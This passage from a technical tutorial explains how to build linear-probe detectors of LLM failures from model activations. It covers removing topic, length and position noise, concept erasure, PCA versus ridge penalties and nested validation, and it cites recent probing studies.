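Position also affects activations in other ways. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) shows that these vectors form a helix. When a model reasons in numbered steps, its activations also encode the step number. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations just before each step of its solutions to maths problems. A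 linear probe recognised step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and steps 3 to 5 with nearly the same accuracy in the deeper layers. Between steps 1 and 2 the activations moved about 170 units, whether the final answer was right or wrong. The move from the last step to the answer averaged 115 units in correct solutions and 102 in incorrect ones. Pooling activations from different steps therefore mixes a large effect of step number with a much smaller effect of correctness.

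The same study gives a rough measure of how much topic and format affect activations. Activations for maths problems and general-knowledge questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.54, although both sets of answers used numbered steps. On maths problems alone, activations with and without the instruction to number the steps had a similarity of 0.41, so format mattered at least as much as subject. Wording had less effect in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which first reduced the activations to a few directions chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones. In those directions, the variance between right and wrong answers was 17 times the variance between five phrasings of the same answer. But the phrasings differed only in openings such as "To be precise", so this was a light test of style.

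Length often predicts failure, but it can be a useful signal in one task and structural noise in another. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer and that length alone often matches more sophisticated detectors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated customers through software tools. Transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) looked for answers that made claims their source documents did not support. Length had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering but only 0.515 on summaries.

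### An example where subtraction works

Suppose a layer has just two coordinates:

x₁ = y + u

x₂ = u + e

Here y is +1 for a failure and −1 for a success, and the two are equally common. The structural noise u, which might be topic, has a standard deviation of 10, and e is a small independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both u and e are normally distributed with mean zero.

| Score | Accuracy |
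|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 54% |
| x₂ alone | 50% |
| first principal component | 52% |
| x₁ − x₂ | 98% |

The noise u is much larger than y in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate contains no information about y. A detector that scores along the class shift, (2, 0), uses only x₁ and stays at 54% however many examples it learns from. The first principal component is almost exactly the sum of the coordinates and holds 99.7% of the variance, but adding the coordinates doubles u. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels u and leaves y − e.

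An engineer who kept only the coordinates that predict failure would discard x₂ and could then do no better than 54%. One who kept only enough components to cover 99% of the variance would discard the second component, which is nearly x₁ − x₂. Irrelevant variation is sometimes most useful when subtracted from another coordinate.

Real models also use directions with little variance. In GPT-2, two of the 768 directions held 90% of the variance after an early block, according to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026). Yet keeping only eight directions, with about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. This result concerns next-word prediction, not error detection, but it is a reason not to equate variance with usefulness.

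Sun, Dong and colleagues subtracted the activation at each reasoning step from the activation at the next, which cancels anything constant across the two steps. Features that included the last such difference predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers. The activation just before the answer reached 0.81 without that difference, so the gain was small.

Logistic regression would find x₁ − x₂ unaided from a few hundred examples with two coordinates, but it is unlikely to find the right direction with 4,096 coordinates and 20 failures. Removing the effects of topic, length and position from the activations first can help, because these properties are known even for unlabelled runs. A team can therefore estimate their effects from thousands of runs and use its few failures to estimate the class shift.

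### Diagnosing the noise

The first step is to record activations exactly as the detector will use them, from the same layer and token. The engineer subtracts the mean, computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and divides each by their sum to get each component's share of the variance. If one component holds most of the variance, the engineer checks which inputs score highest on it and which coordinates have the largest weights. If the large weights fall on one or two coordinates and the top-scoring inputs are all one kind of token, this suggests massive activations. Ning and colleagues warn that a few vectors of unusual length can hide the structure among the others, so it makes sense to exclude those tokens and recompute the components.

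Next, the engineer tests what the leading components, perhaps the first 20, track. A regression measures how well each component's score predicts length, position or step number, and a small classifier measures how well it predicts topic. The engineer also computes each component's AUROC for failure, first over all runs and then among runs with the same topic and similar length.

The comparison between those two AUROCs guides the choice of remedy:

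- A component that tracks length and has an AUROC near 0.5 both times is a candidate for removal.
- If its AUROC is high overall but near 0.5 within topics, it mostly reflects which topics are hard. That helps only where new runs have the same mix of topics and the same pattern of difficulty.
- If it separates failures within topics as well, it carries error signal, and removing it whole would be a mistake.

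A component with an AUROC of 0.5 could still help the probe, as x₂ does in the example. A safer test is to fit the probe with and without the component and compare the results on held-out runs. Every mean, slope and removed direction must be estimated from the training runs alone, or information about the test runs will leak into the detector.

### Centring and standardising

Centring subtracts the mean activation m from every activation, x → x − m. It matters for methods that compare directions. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used regression to predict how similar a model's activations for different words were, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.503 to 0.587 with centring. Centring doesn't affect logistic regression if the penalty excludes the constant b, because b can absorb the shift.

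Centring assumes that the mean is the same for every input the detector will receive. If the mean shifts between training and use, all the scores move together and the old threshold becomes wrong. Subtracting each run's own average can also remove the error signal, because a run that fails throughout may differ from a successful one in that average. A better overall figure can also be misleading. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the correlation between the activations and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 across all demographic groups, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

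*Compression Hacking* (2025) describes an older method for word vectors that subtracts the common mean and then removes the top principal components, on the assumption that they contain nothing useful. In Aiersilan's work, the leading components separated true answers from false ones on one benchmark, so using the method there would have removed part of the signal.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

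x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Rathmayr and colleagues give the main reason to do this before fitting a probe with an L2 penalty. The penalty treats all weights alike, so it barely affects coordinates with high variance. To move the score by 1, a coordinate that varies by 100 needs a weight of 0.01, while one that varies by 0.1 needs a weight of 10, which incurs a penalty a million times larger.

When we standardise, we assume that a coordinate's original scale is unrelated to its usefulness. If a coordinate is nearly constant, dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies whatever noise it contains. Massive activations cause the opposite problem by inflating the standard deviation. For example, if a coordinate is 2,557 at one token in 1,000 and close to zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 81, so standardising shrinks an ordinary variation of 0.5 to 0.006, along with any error signal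 in it. Excluding the tokens with massive activations when computing the standard deviations avoids this.

Standardising also does not remove noise that several coordinates share. In the two-coordinate example, the first component still holds 99.7% of the variance afterwards. Whitening by the full covariance would deal with shared noise, but estimating that covariance requires far more data.

### Group means and paired answers

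When topic is the main source of structural noise, the engineer can compute the mean activation for each topic and subtract it from that topic's runs. This assumes that each topic shifts the activations of all its runs by the same amount, and that every new run has a known topic whose mean has already been computed.

Subtracting topic means also removes part of the error signal when some topics are harder than others. Suppose two equally common topics have failure rates of 80% and 20%. Knowing only the topic gives an AUROC of 0.80, and the subtraction removes all of this information. It also weakens the part of the signal unrelated to topic, because the hard topic's mean contains 80% of the class shift and the easy topic's mean contains 20%. After subtraction, the average failure and the average success differ by only 64% of the class shift. Computing each topic's mean from its successes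 alone preserves the class shift but still discards the information that one topic is harder.

A more precise control is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. For N questions with one failed answer and one successful answer each, the estimated class shift is

δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ,fail − xᵢ,success)

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the question contributes equally to both. In the two-coordinate example, if 50 failures and 50 successes come from unrelated questions, the estimated shift in x₁ has a standard error of 2, as large as the shift itself. If they instead come in 50 pairs, each a failure and a success with the same u, that error disappears.

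But pairing removes u only from the estimate of the direction. A new answer still contains its own u, and scoring it along the paired direction still gives 54%. Pairing works much better for choosing among several answers to one question, because all the candidates share u. Pairing also discards difficulty, which predicts failure, and leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

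Cho and colleagues used the paired answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their probes reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models. Answer length alone scored 0.54, so it barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones in this dataset.

Pairing can leave other differences in place. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Given two answers to one question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the result usually appeared later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of the pairs where this was true and 52% of the rest. It was probably detecting whether the model had already committed to an answer.

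Artificial pairs carry a similar risk. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning and compared each run with an unaltered run on the same question. They kept only pairs in which both runs reached the right final answer, so that the average difference between the runs would capture hidden error correction. Linear probes separated the two kinds of run with AUROCs of at least 0.996, but the difference in text might explain this. Phan and colleagues also show that runs that recovered from the mistake differ internally from runs that did not, although both contain corrupted reasoning. This is evidence of something beyond the text, but their average difference still compares corrupted reasoning with clean reasoning, so it may combine the effect of the altered text with that of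 error correction.

### Regressing out length

A quantity such as length calls for residualising, which means predicting each coordinate from the quantity and keeping only what the prediction misses. With L for length, the engineer fits a straight line to each coordinate on the training data and subtracts it:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL)

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) recorded a model's 2,560 activation coordinates before it attempted each of 444 programming tasks, then regressed each coordinate on prompt length and kept the residuals. Prompt length alone predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657. The probe scored 0.881 on the original activations and 0.842 on the residuals, so most of its signal did not depend linearly on length. Linear regression removes only linear effects, so if a coordinate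 follows the logarithm or square of length, some of that dependence remains.

An alternative is to residualise the detector's final score. Naagarajan and Streif regressed their detector's score on the logarithm of transcript length, and its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adjusts a probe's log odds for difficulty, problem source, answer length and reasoning length. In another of the paper's tests, a simple length rule beat both probes in all 20 runs, which shows why such controls are needed. Adjusting the score is a useful check on how far a detector depends on length, but it does not help the probe find a better direction.

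Neither version shows whether length is a distraction or a symptom of failure. A stuck agent may keep trying and produce a long transcript, so regressing out length can discard evidence of the failure. The fall from 0.787 to 0.679 could mean that the detector had partly been measuring length, or that the adjustment removed real signs of failure. The slope may also differ between tasks, as it would for the airline and retail runs, and a single line through both would then fit neither.

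Balancing the data avoids the need to fit a line. Sun, Dong and colleagues resampled their maths solutions so that correct and incorrect ones had similar lengths, and the AUROC was 0.847, only about 0.02 lower than without balancing. However, balancing discards examples, which is a serious drawback for a team with only 20 failures.

### Erasing a concept

Residualising requires the length or topic of every new run. Linear concept erasure needs it only during fitting. It finds the direction v, scaled to length 1, along which the activations move when the unwanted concept changes, and removes that direction from every activation:

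x̃ = x − v(v·x)

For two topics, v is the difference between their mean activations. For a quantity such as length, v is the vector of regression slopes bⱼ. In the two-coordinate example, a change in u moves both coordinates equally, so v is the diagonal (1, 1). Erasing v leaves only x₁ − x₂, and accuracy rises to 98%.

The weights of a probe trained to predict the concept point in a different direction, and erasing that direction can fail badly. The best linear prediction of u is roughly 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. Removing that direction leaves 4x₁ − x₂ = 4y + 3u − e, which still gives only 55%. Iterative nullspace projection, an established erasure method, repeats this step until no probe can predict the concept. In two dimensions, the second round would delete everything that remained, including y. A wide layer has more dimensions, but each round still risks removing part of the error signal.

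Cleaning the detector's weights has the same effect as cleaning the activations, since x̃·w equals x·(w − v(v·w)). *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related technique for filtering topic or style out of an estimated direction. The technique compares how activations vary for the target concept and for other concepts, then suppresses the variation they share. The review adds that a good fit to the calibration data does not guarantee success on a new topic or model.

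Erasure assumes that the concept and the errors lie in different directions. If the cosine between v and the class shift is c, erasure leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the shift. In the earlier model with equal noise in all directions, a detector that knew the true direction was 93% accurate. Erasing a concept with c = 0.5 would lower that to 90%, and with c = 0.9 to 74%. Hard topics create overlap because the difference between a hard topic's mean and an easy topic's mean includes part of the class shift. Estimating v from successes alone avoids this. In the extreme case, the two directions coincide. When Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction from five models, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

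## Reducing dimension without labels, and regularising instead

Subtracting the effects of topic, length and position does not reduce the number of dimensions in an activation, so a team with 20 recorded failures still has thousands of weights to fit. The team can keep only some directions, chosen without the failure labels, or keep them all and penalise large weights. The two methods have similar effects, but penalising weights across all dimensions performed slightly better in the two studies that tuned both.

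### Principal components followed by a probe

The usual way to choose directions without labels is to keep the leading principal components:

1. Record activations from N runs, labelled or not. Subtract their mean m, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation if the scales differ widely.
2. Compute the k principal components with the largest eigenvalues and stack them as the rows of a matrix W, which has k rows and d columns.
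3. Turn each labelled activation into k numbers, z = W(x − m).
4. Fit a logistic regression to these k numbers, which gives k weights w′ and a constant b.
5. Score each new run with w′·z + b.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a probe fitted after projection back into an ordinary full-width probe. The converted probe has weights w = Wᵀw′ and constant b − w·m, and gives exactly the same scores. The projection therefore saves almost no time once the detector is running. It matters during fitting because it restricts the weight vector to a combination of k components, which leaves k + 1 numbers to estimate instead of d + 1.

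PCA on N runs gives at most N − 1 components with nonzero variance. With PCA fitted to 100 labelled runs, a probe that uses all 99 components can still fit any labels on those runs, so PCA hasn't helped. Without a penalty, truncation helps only when the number of components kept is well below the number of labelled examples.

### When the leading components keep the class shift

The components do not depend on the labels, but the class shift still affects them, because two separated groups are more spread out than one. If a share π of runs fail, and both groups have the same covariance C_w, the covariance of all runs together is

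C = C_w + π(1 − π) δδᵀ

where δ is the class shift. The shift thus adds a variance of π(1 − π)‖δ‖² along its own direction. Whether it reaches the leading components depends on how that variance compares with the structural noise.

Take the earlier two-class model, with a class shift of length 3 and a variance of 1 in every direction within each class. If 20% of runs fail, the variance along the shift is 1 + 0.16 × 9 = 2.44, and with unlimited data the first component would be the class shift itself. With N runs, sampling noise tilts the estimate. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, use a known result for the size of the tilt. Write λ for the largest eigenvalue, here 2.44. In high dimensions the squared cosine between the estimated and the true component is close to

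(1 − (d/N)/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + (d/N)/(λ − 1))

if N exceeds d/(λ − 1)², and close to zero otherwise.

At a width of 4,096, the first component is useless with fewer than about 1,980 runs. With 10,000 unlabelled runs, the squared cosine is 0.62, and scoring along the component gives an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.65 for the class shift estimated from 20 failures and 80 successes. Labels are then needed only to determine which end of the component means failure, which is easy. But if only 5% of runs fail, the threshold rises to about 22,400 runs, so 10,000 runs don't help.

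Real activations also have structural noise with far more variance than this, so the shift may fall in the tenth or the two-hundredth component. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in one layer, a probe's truth direction held between 0.49% and 29.3% of the variance across nine tasks. In seven of the nine, some other single direction held more.

Plots of the first two components vary in the same way. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), such plots cleanly separated true from false templated statements about cities. They failed on open-domain claims, where differences in wording and syntax dominated the variance. A failed plot is weak evidence that the classes are inseparable, though. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) points out that classes can overlap completely in two components out of 3,072 while a full-width probe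 still separates them.

Class differences can also be concentrated in far fewer components than variance is. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured both for three image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The first 60 components held between 59% and 73% of the variance, while the first 40 held at least 98.5% of the squared differences between class means. Keeping only a few dozen components therefore loses almost none of the difference between those classes. However, the classes are kinds of object, which the networks learned to distinguish, so there is less reason to expect the same for right and wrong answers.

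Yao and colleagues studied how language models represent rhetorical questions, which make a point instead of seeking an answer, in posts from Twitter and Reddit. For probes that score along the difference between class means, using 64 components instead of the full width changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 at every layer. They explain this by noting that the 64th component held well under 1% of the variance, so each later component must hold even less. That argument is incomplete, because thousands of tiny shares can add up to a large one. A better explanation may be that a mean-difference score depends little on low-variance components, so dropping them hardly changes the ranking. Logistic regression can give those components large weights, but Yao and colleagues did not report the same comparison for their logistic probes, which reached higher AUROCs than the mean-difference probes on the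 Twitter data.

### Using the leading directions as the detector

One earlier method went further and used the leading directions to guess the labels. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, started from a collection of a model's answers, some right and some wrong, with no labels. They subtracted the mean activation and computed the singular vectors of the data, which for centred data are the principal components. Each answer then received the score

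ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (x·vⱼ)²

where x is the centred activation, vⱼ is the j-th singular vector and σⱼ its singular value. The method treats answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true, and trains a small neural network on these guessed labels. On TruthfulQA, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it reached an AUROC of 0.786. A classifier with real labels reached 0.810, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.622.

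The score is high for answers far from the centre in either direction, so it works only if false answers lie farther out than true ones. Du and colleagues justify this by assuming that most answers are true, which places the centre of the data near the true ones. In the two-class model, if the leading direction is exactly the class shift, the squared score has an AUROC of 0.88 when 20% of answers are false. The AUROC falls to 0.5 when 50% are false, because both groups are equally far from the centre, and to 0.12 when 80% are false, so the guessed labels would be mostly backwards.

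HaloScope also needed some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the threshold and k. They also set aside a quarter of TruthfulQA for testing, which left about 510 questions as unlabelled data. A probe trained on the 100 labelled answers would have been a useful comparison.

### Random projection

Random projection chooses its directions without using any data. An engineer fills a d × k matrix with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then uses QR decomposition to make the columns perpendicular and of length 1. Multiplying each activation by this matrix gives k numbers for the probe. If k is large enough, the projection nearly preserves the relative distances between stored activations, which makes it useful for fast search.

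Random projection is a poor way to find a class shift, as the earlier example with 20 random dimensions showed. In the two-class model with 200 labelled examples, going from 4,096 dimensions to 512 random ones lowers the accuracy of the averaged direction from 68% to 57%. The projection reduces the sampling noise and the signal in the same proportion, and a weaker signal is harder to detect against the variation in each new activation.

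Random projection is more useful as a control. If it improves a probe as much as PCA does, the gain came from having fewer weights to fit, not from PCA's choice of components.

### Grounding Probes: projection against a tuned penalty

Rathmayr and colleagues tested PCA on answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. A separate "observer" model reads the documents, the question and the finished answer. Their detector uses the observer's activations instead of those of the model that wrote the answer, so it also works for models whose internals are private. The pipeline averages a middle layer's activations over the answer's tokens, standardises each coordinate, keeps 512 principal components and fits a logistic regression. They trained it on 15,090 answers in which human annotators had marked unsupported claims, and tested it on 2,700.

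| AUROC on test answers | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions, default penalty | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| 256 components | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.881 |
| 512 components | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| 1,024 components | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.882 |

Without PCA, the larger Qwen observers did worse than the smallest one, probably because their activations are wider and give the probe more weights to overfit with. The 14B observer's full-width probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.801 on new ones. With PCA the order reversed, and the gap between training and test AUROC fell to about 0.01 for every observer.

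PCA's advantage disappeared when Rathmayr and colleagues tuned the penalty on the full-width probes, which they had first left at its default. Software usually states the penalty as its inverse, C. In scikit-learn, a common library, C corresponds to α = 1/(2nC) in the loss function given earlier, so the default C = 1 with 15,090 examples means an α of about 0.00003. They tried 11 values of C and chose among them using only the training answers. The full-width probes then scored between 0.886 and 0.900, beating the 512-component probes by 0.006 to 0.010 for every observer. If anything, the comparison favoured PCA, because they had chosen 512 components based on results on the test answers.

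They kept PCA anyway, because they had decided beforehand to switch only for a gain of more than 0.015, and PCA with the default penalty needs no search. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but PCA's benefit here was convenience.

Other choices in the pipeline mattered about as much. In cross-validation on 5,000 training answers, averaging activations over the answer's tokens gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803, while using only the second-last token gave 0.632 to 0.703 at the best layer. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. Asking the observer whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728 on the test set, far below any of the probes, although Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one wording of the question. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the 14B probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so the probe did not depend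 much on length.

An untuned penalty may also explain gains that other researchers have credited to PCA. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026), which tried to detect false answers from models that take both images and text, reports that PCA consistently improved its probes, but all the probes used the same penalty setting, C = 1. By contrast, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports nearly identical results from keeping 100 components and keeping all of them, and changing the strength of the penalty also made little difference.

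### When many of the labels are wrong

Wrong labels make overfitting worse, because a probe with enough free weights will fit the mistakes as well. Wang and Zhang measured this with three frozen networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with 512 features each, and EfficientNet-B0, with 1,280. They replaced a share of the labels on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with wrong ones, trained logistic regressions on the features to classify the images, and tested them on 10,000 correctly labelled images. For each network, they varied the number of leading components the regressions used, then repeated the experiment with the same numbers of random directions.

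With correct labels, a probe on all the features did at least as well as one on fewer. With 40% of labels wrong, the accuracy of the full-width probe on EfficientNet-B0 features fell from 88.8% to 49.0%, while a probe on about 60 PCA components reached 85.0%, a gain of 36 points. PCA gained about 13 points on each of the other two networks. Random projection gained 27 points on EfficientNet-B0, and roughly 40% to 75% of PCA's gain across all the noisy settings. Much of PCA's improvement therefore came from limiting the probe's ability to fit wrong labels, and the rest came from keeping the leading components, which hold nearly all the class differences.

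These figures use the number of components that did best on the test images. Wang and Zhang therefore ran a fairer comparison, fitting on 4,000 images with noisy labels and choosing the settings on 1,000 with correct labels.

| Features and share of wrong labels | All dimensions, C = 1 | PCA, C = 1 | PCA, tuned C | All dimensions, tuned C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20% | 72.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
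| ResNet-18, 40% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16, 20% | 69.1% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16, 40% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, 20% | 69.9% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, 40% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The tuned penalty on all dimensions performed best in every row. Wang and Zhang therefore recommend PCA as a diagnostic, because plotting accuracy against the number of components shows where the default probe starts to fit wrong labels.

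PCA helped less on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. With 20% wrong labels, using every feature was still best. PCA gained 1.7 points at 40% wrong labels and 4.3 points at 60%. When part of the network was also retrained on noisy labels, keeping most or all of the components worked best, though this was tried only once.

The wrong labels in these experiments were random, but labelling mistakes in error detection rarely are. A grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format makes the same mistake repeatedly, and that mistake may lie along one of the leading components. If it does, neither PCA nor a penalty would stop the probe from learning it.

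### Why a penalty acts like a soft truncation

The effect of an L2 penalty has an exact form when the loss is squared error, a combination known as ridge regression. The fit minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

on centred activations and labels. Express w in terms of the principal components of the labelled data. Let λⱼ be the variance along component j, and cⱼ the covariance between that component's score and the label. Setting the derivative to zero gives (λⱼ + α)wⱼ = cⱼ. Without the penalty, the weight would be cⱼ/λⱼ. The penalty therefore multiplies each component's contribution by

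λⱼ / (λⱼ + α)

PCA multiplies the first k contributions by 1 and the rest by 0. Ridge replaces this sudden cut with a gradual one.

| Variance along the component | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge with α = 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| PCA with two components | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula also shows why low-variance components cause trouble. With few examples, cⱼ is never exactly zero, even for a component unrelated to failure. Dividing this small accidental covariance by a tiny λⱼ would give a large weight. The penalty prevents that by adding α to the denominator. Logistic regression has no exact formula like this, but its loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum, so the penalty shrinks its weights in a similar way.

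Ridge shrinks components gradually, which is an advantage when low-variance components hold a little signal, as they did in Wang and Zhang's image features. It keeps some of the signal that PCA would discard. Ridge also shrinks the components that PCA would leave untouched.

Both methods favour directions with high variance, whether or not these relate to failure. A method such as partial least squares takes that relationship into account. In the two-coordinate example, where the first component is nearly pure noise, keeping only that component discards the useful direction, while ridge with α = 0.1 retains 86% of its contribution. A much larger α would remove most of it too. Standardising the coordinates changes their variances and therefore which directions either method suppresses, so it is worth testing both with and without it.

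### How many components the theory recommends

Njaradi and colleagues derive the best number of components under the spiked covariance model, a simplified setting where activations have variance λ in one direction, called the spike, and variance 1 in every other direction. An engineer computes k components from N unlabelled activations, then fits an unpenalised regression on n separate labelled ones. Each labelled activation x has a numerical label y = x·w* + ε, where w* holds the true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². The results carry over only loosely to success and failure labels.

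When both datasets have the same spike, the expected squared error in the fitted weights has three parts:

- Missing signal is the part of w* that the fit cannot recover, either because it lies outside the k components or because n examples are too few to determine it.
- Leaked signal arises because the spike makes kept and discarded directions correlate. The regression then credits some of the discarded signal to the kept directions, which gives them wrong weights. This part was small in the settings that Njaradi and colleagues examined.
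- Variance comes from label noise and from discarded signal that looks like noise. The fit multiplies it by min(γ, 1)/|γ − 1|, where γ = k/n.

With 200 labelled examples, that multiplier is 0.11 for 20 components, 1 for 100 and 19 for 190. It becomes infinite at 200 components (k = n), where exactly one set of weights fits every training label, noise included, and those weights may have to be enormous. With more components, many sets of weights fit perfectly and the method picks the smallest, so the multiplier falls again, reaching 0.05 at 4,096 components. But 200 examples can then recover only about 5% of the squared signal outside the spike, so the low variance at full width doesn't show that the probe is good.

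When the labels depend mainly on the spike, the best k depends on how much data there is of each kind:

- With few unlabelled and few labelled examples, the estimated components are unreliable, and it is better to keep them all.
- With many unlabelled and few labelled examples, strong compression is best, sometimes down to one component.
- With many labelled examples, the regression can find the useful directions itself, so there is little reason to drop any.

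Teams building error detectors will often be in the second position, provided the failure signal lies along the leading components. For unlimited unlabelled data and n larger than d, the theory gives the point at which dropping even a few components stops helping:

n > d × (1 + 1/(S(1 − r²)))

Here S is ‖w*‖²/σ², the strength of the signal relative to the label noise, and r is the cosine between w* and the spike. Suppose d = 4,096 and r² = 0.75. If S = 9, it takes about 5,900 labelled examples to justify keeping every component. With noisier labels (S = 1), it takes about 20,500.

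These results are all for regression without a penalty. When Njaradi and colleagues added a ridge penalty, compression helped over a smaller range of dataset sizes. With a strong enough penalty, the error peak disappeared, as did the range around it where compression helped. This is consistent with the results of Rathmayr and colleagues and of Wang and Zhang, who found that PCA gave no further improvement when the penalty was tuned.

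Njaradi and colleagues also tested the predictions on Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. They used 10 snapshots of the 70-million-parameter model, which has 512-dimensional activations, and used the amount of training as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data. The probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With 2,000 labelled sentences, compression helped most in the snapshots with the most training. With all 67,349, accuracy kept rising as more components were kept, up to all 512. With only 100, the best number of components was again high and varied between runs, perhaps because sentiment aligns poorly with the leading components.

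In a wider test on nine language tasks, replacing 80% of the labels with random ones lowered the average best number of components from 185 to 99 in the 70-million-parameter model and from 321 to 147 in a 410-million-parameter model. The best number varied widely between tasks. For the smaller model with no labels replaced, it was 364 on one task and 8 on another.

The trends support the theory, but the finding that PCA always matched or beat the full width is weaker evidence than it seems. For each setting, the researchers picked the best k on the same validation sentences that they used to report accuracy. The full width was one of the options, so the best k could not do worse than the full width, apart from small differences between training runs. The researchers also fixed the penalty at a small value, so they did not compare PCA with a well-tuned probe.

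### Choosing the number of components and the penalty

The best number of components varied so much across the Pythia tasks that no fixed number is safe. Within a single task the exact number often matters little, so a coarse search is enough. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each quantity probed varied by at most 5 percentage points between 4 and 64 components. The best number for one model may also be wrong for another. The hallucinated-word detector in *HalluWord* (2026) did best with 512 components on the model it was trained on, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 68.3%. When its developers adapted it to five other models, 512 was the worst of the four numbers they tried.

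Like the choice of layer, the choice of settings needs its own data. Nested validation provides this by splitting the data twice:

1. Divide the labelled runs into five outer folds. Keep all runs on the same question or task in one fold, as Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did when they reduced 10,752 dimensions to 128 for a probe of how models respond to errors in their own reasoning.
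2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the rest into four inner folds, again by question.
3. For each combination of k and α, fit the mean, the scaling, the components and the probe on three inner folds, then compute the AUROC on the fourth. Rotate until each inner fold has served once, and average. Unlabelled runs can help to fit the components if they do not share questions with the held-out runs.
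4. Find the combination with the highest average. Among those within one standard error of it, take the one with the fewest components, and then the largest α.
5. Refit with those settings on all four inner folds and score the outer fold once. Repeat for the other outer folds and report the average.
6. To build the detector for use, repeat the inner search on all the labelled runs.

A sensible grid doubles k from 4 upwards and includes the full width, so that the search also tests using no PCA. It varies α by factors of ten, from a value that barely changes the fit to one that shrinks every weight almost to zero. If there is time to tune only one setting, the evidence favours tuning α at full width. PCA with a few hundred components is a reasonable substitute if there are thousands of labelled examples and no time to tune anything.

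Checking validation labels by hand is a better use of time than checking the same number of training labels. If there are two classes and a share η of the validation labels is wrong at random, a true accuracy of A is measured as η + (1 − 2η)A. On average, the best setting still scores highest, but at η = 0.4 the differences between settings shrink to a fifth of their true size. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change which setting scores highest.

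With 20 failures and 80 successes, each inner fold contains about four failures and 16 successes. An AUROC of 0.75 measured on so few runs has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so a search over dozens of combinations would mostly select ones that scored well by chance. A team with this little data should try three or four values of α at full width, repeat the whole procedure over many random splits, and ignore small differences between settings.

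## Reducing dimension with labelled successes and failures

Labels let a team look for the directions in which failures differ from successes, rather than assuming that the leading principal components capture the class shift. But 20 failures give only a noisy estimate of those directions. Four common methods are the difference of class means, Fisher's linear discriminant, partial least squares (PLS), and the selection of single coordinates or neurons. The first three start from the class shift and differ in how much they adjust it for correlated noise.

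### The difference of class means

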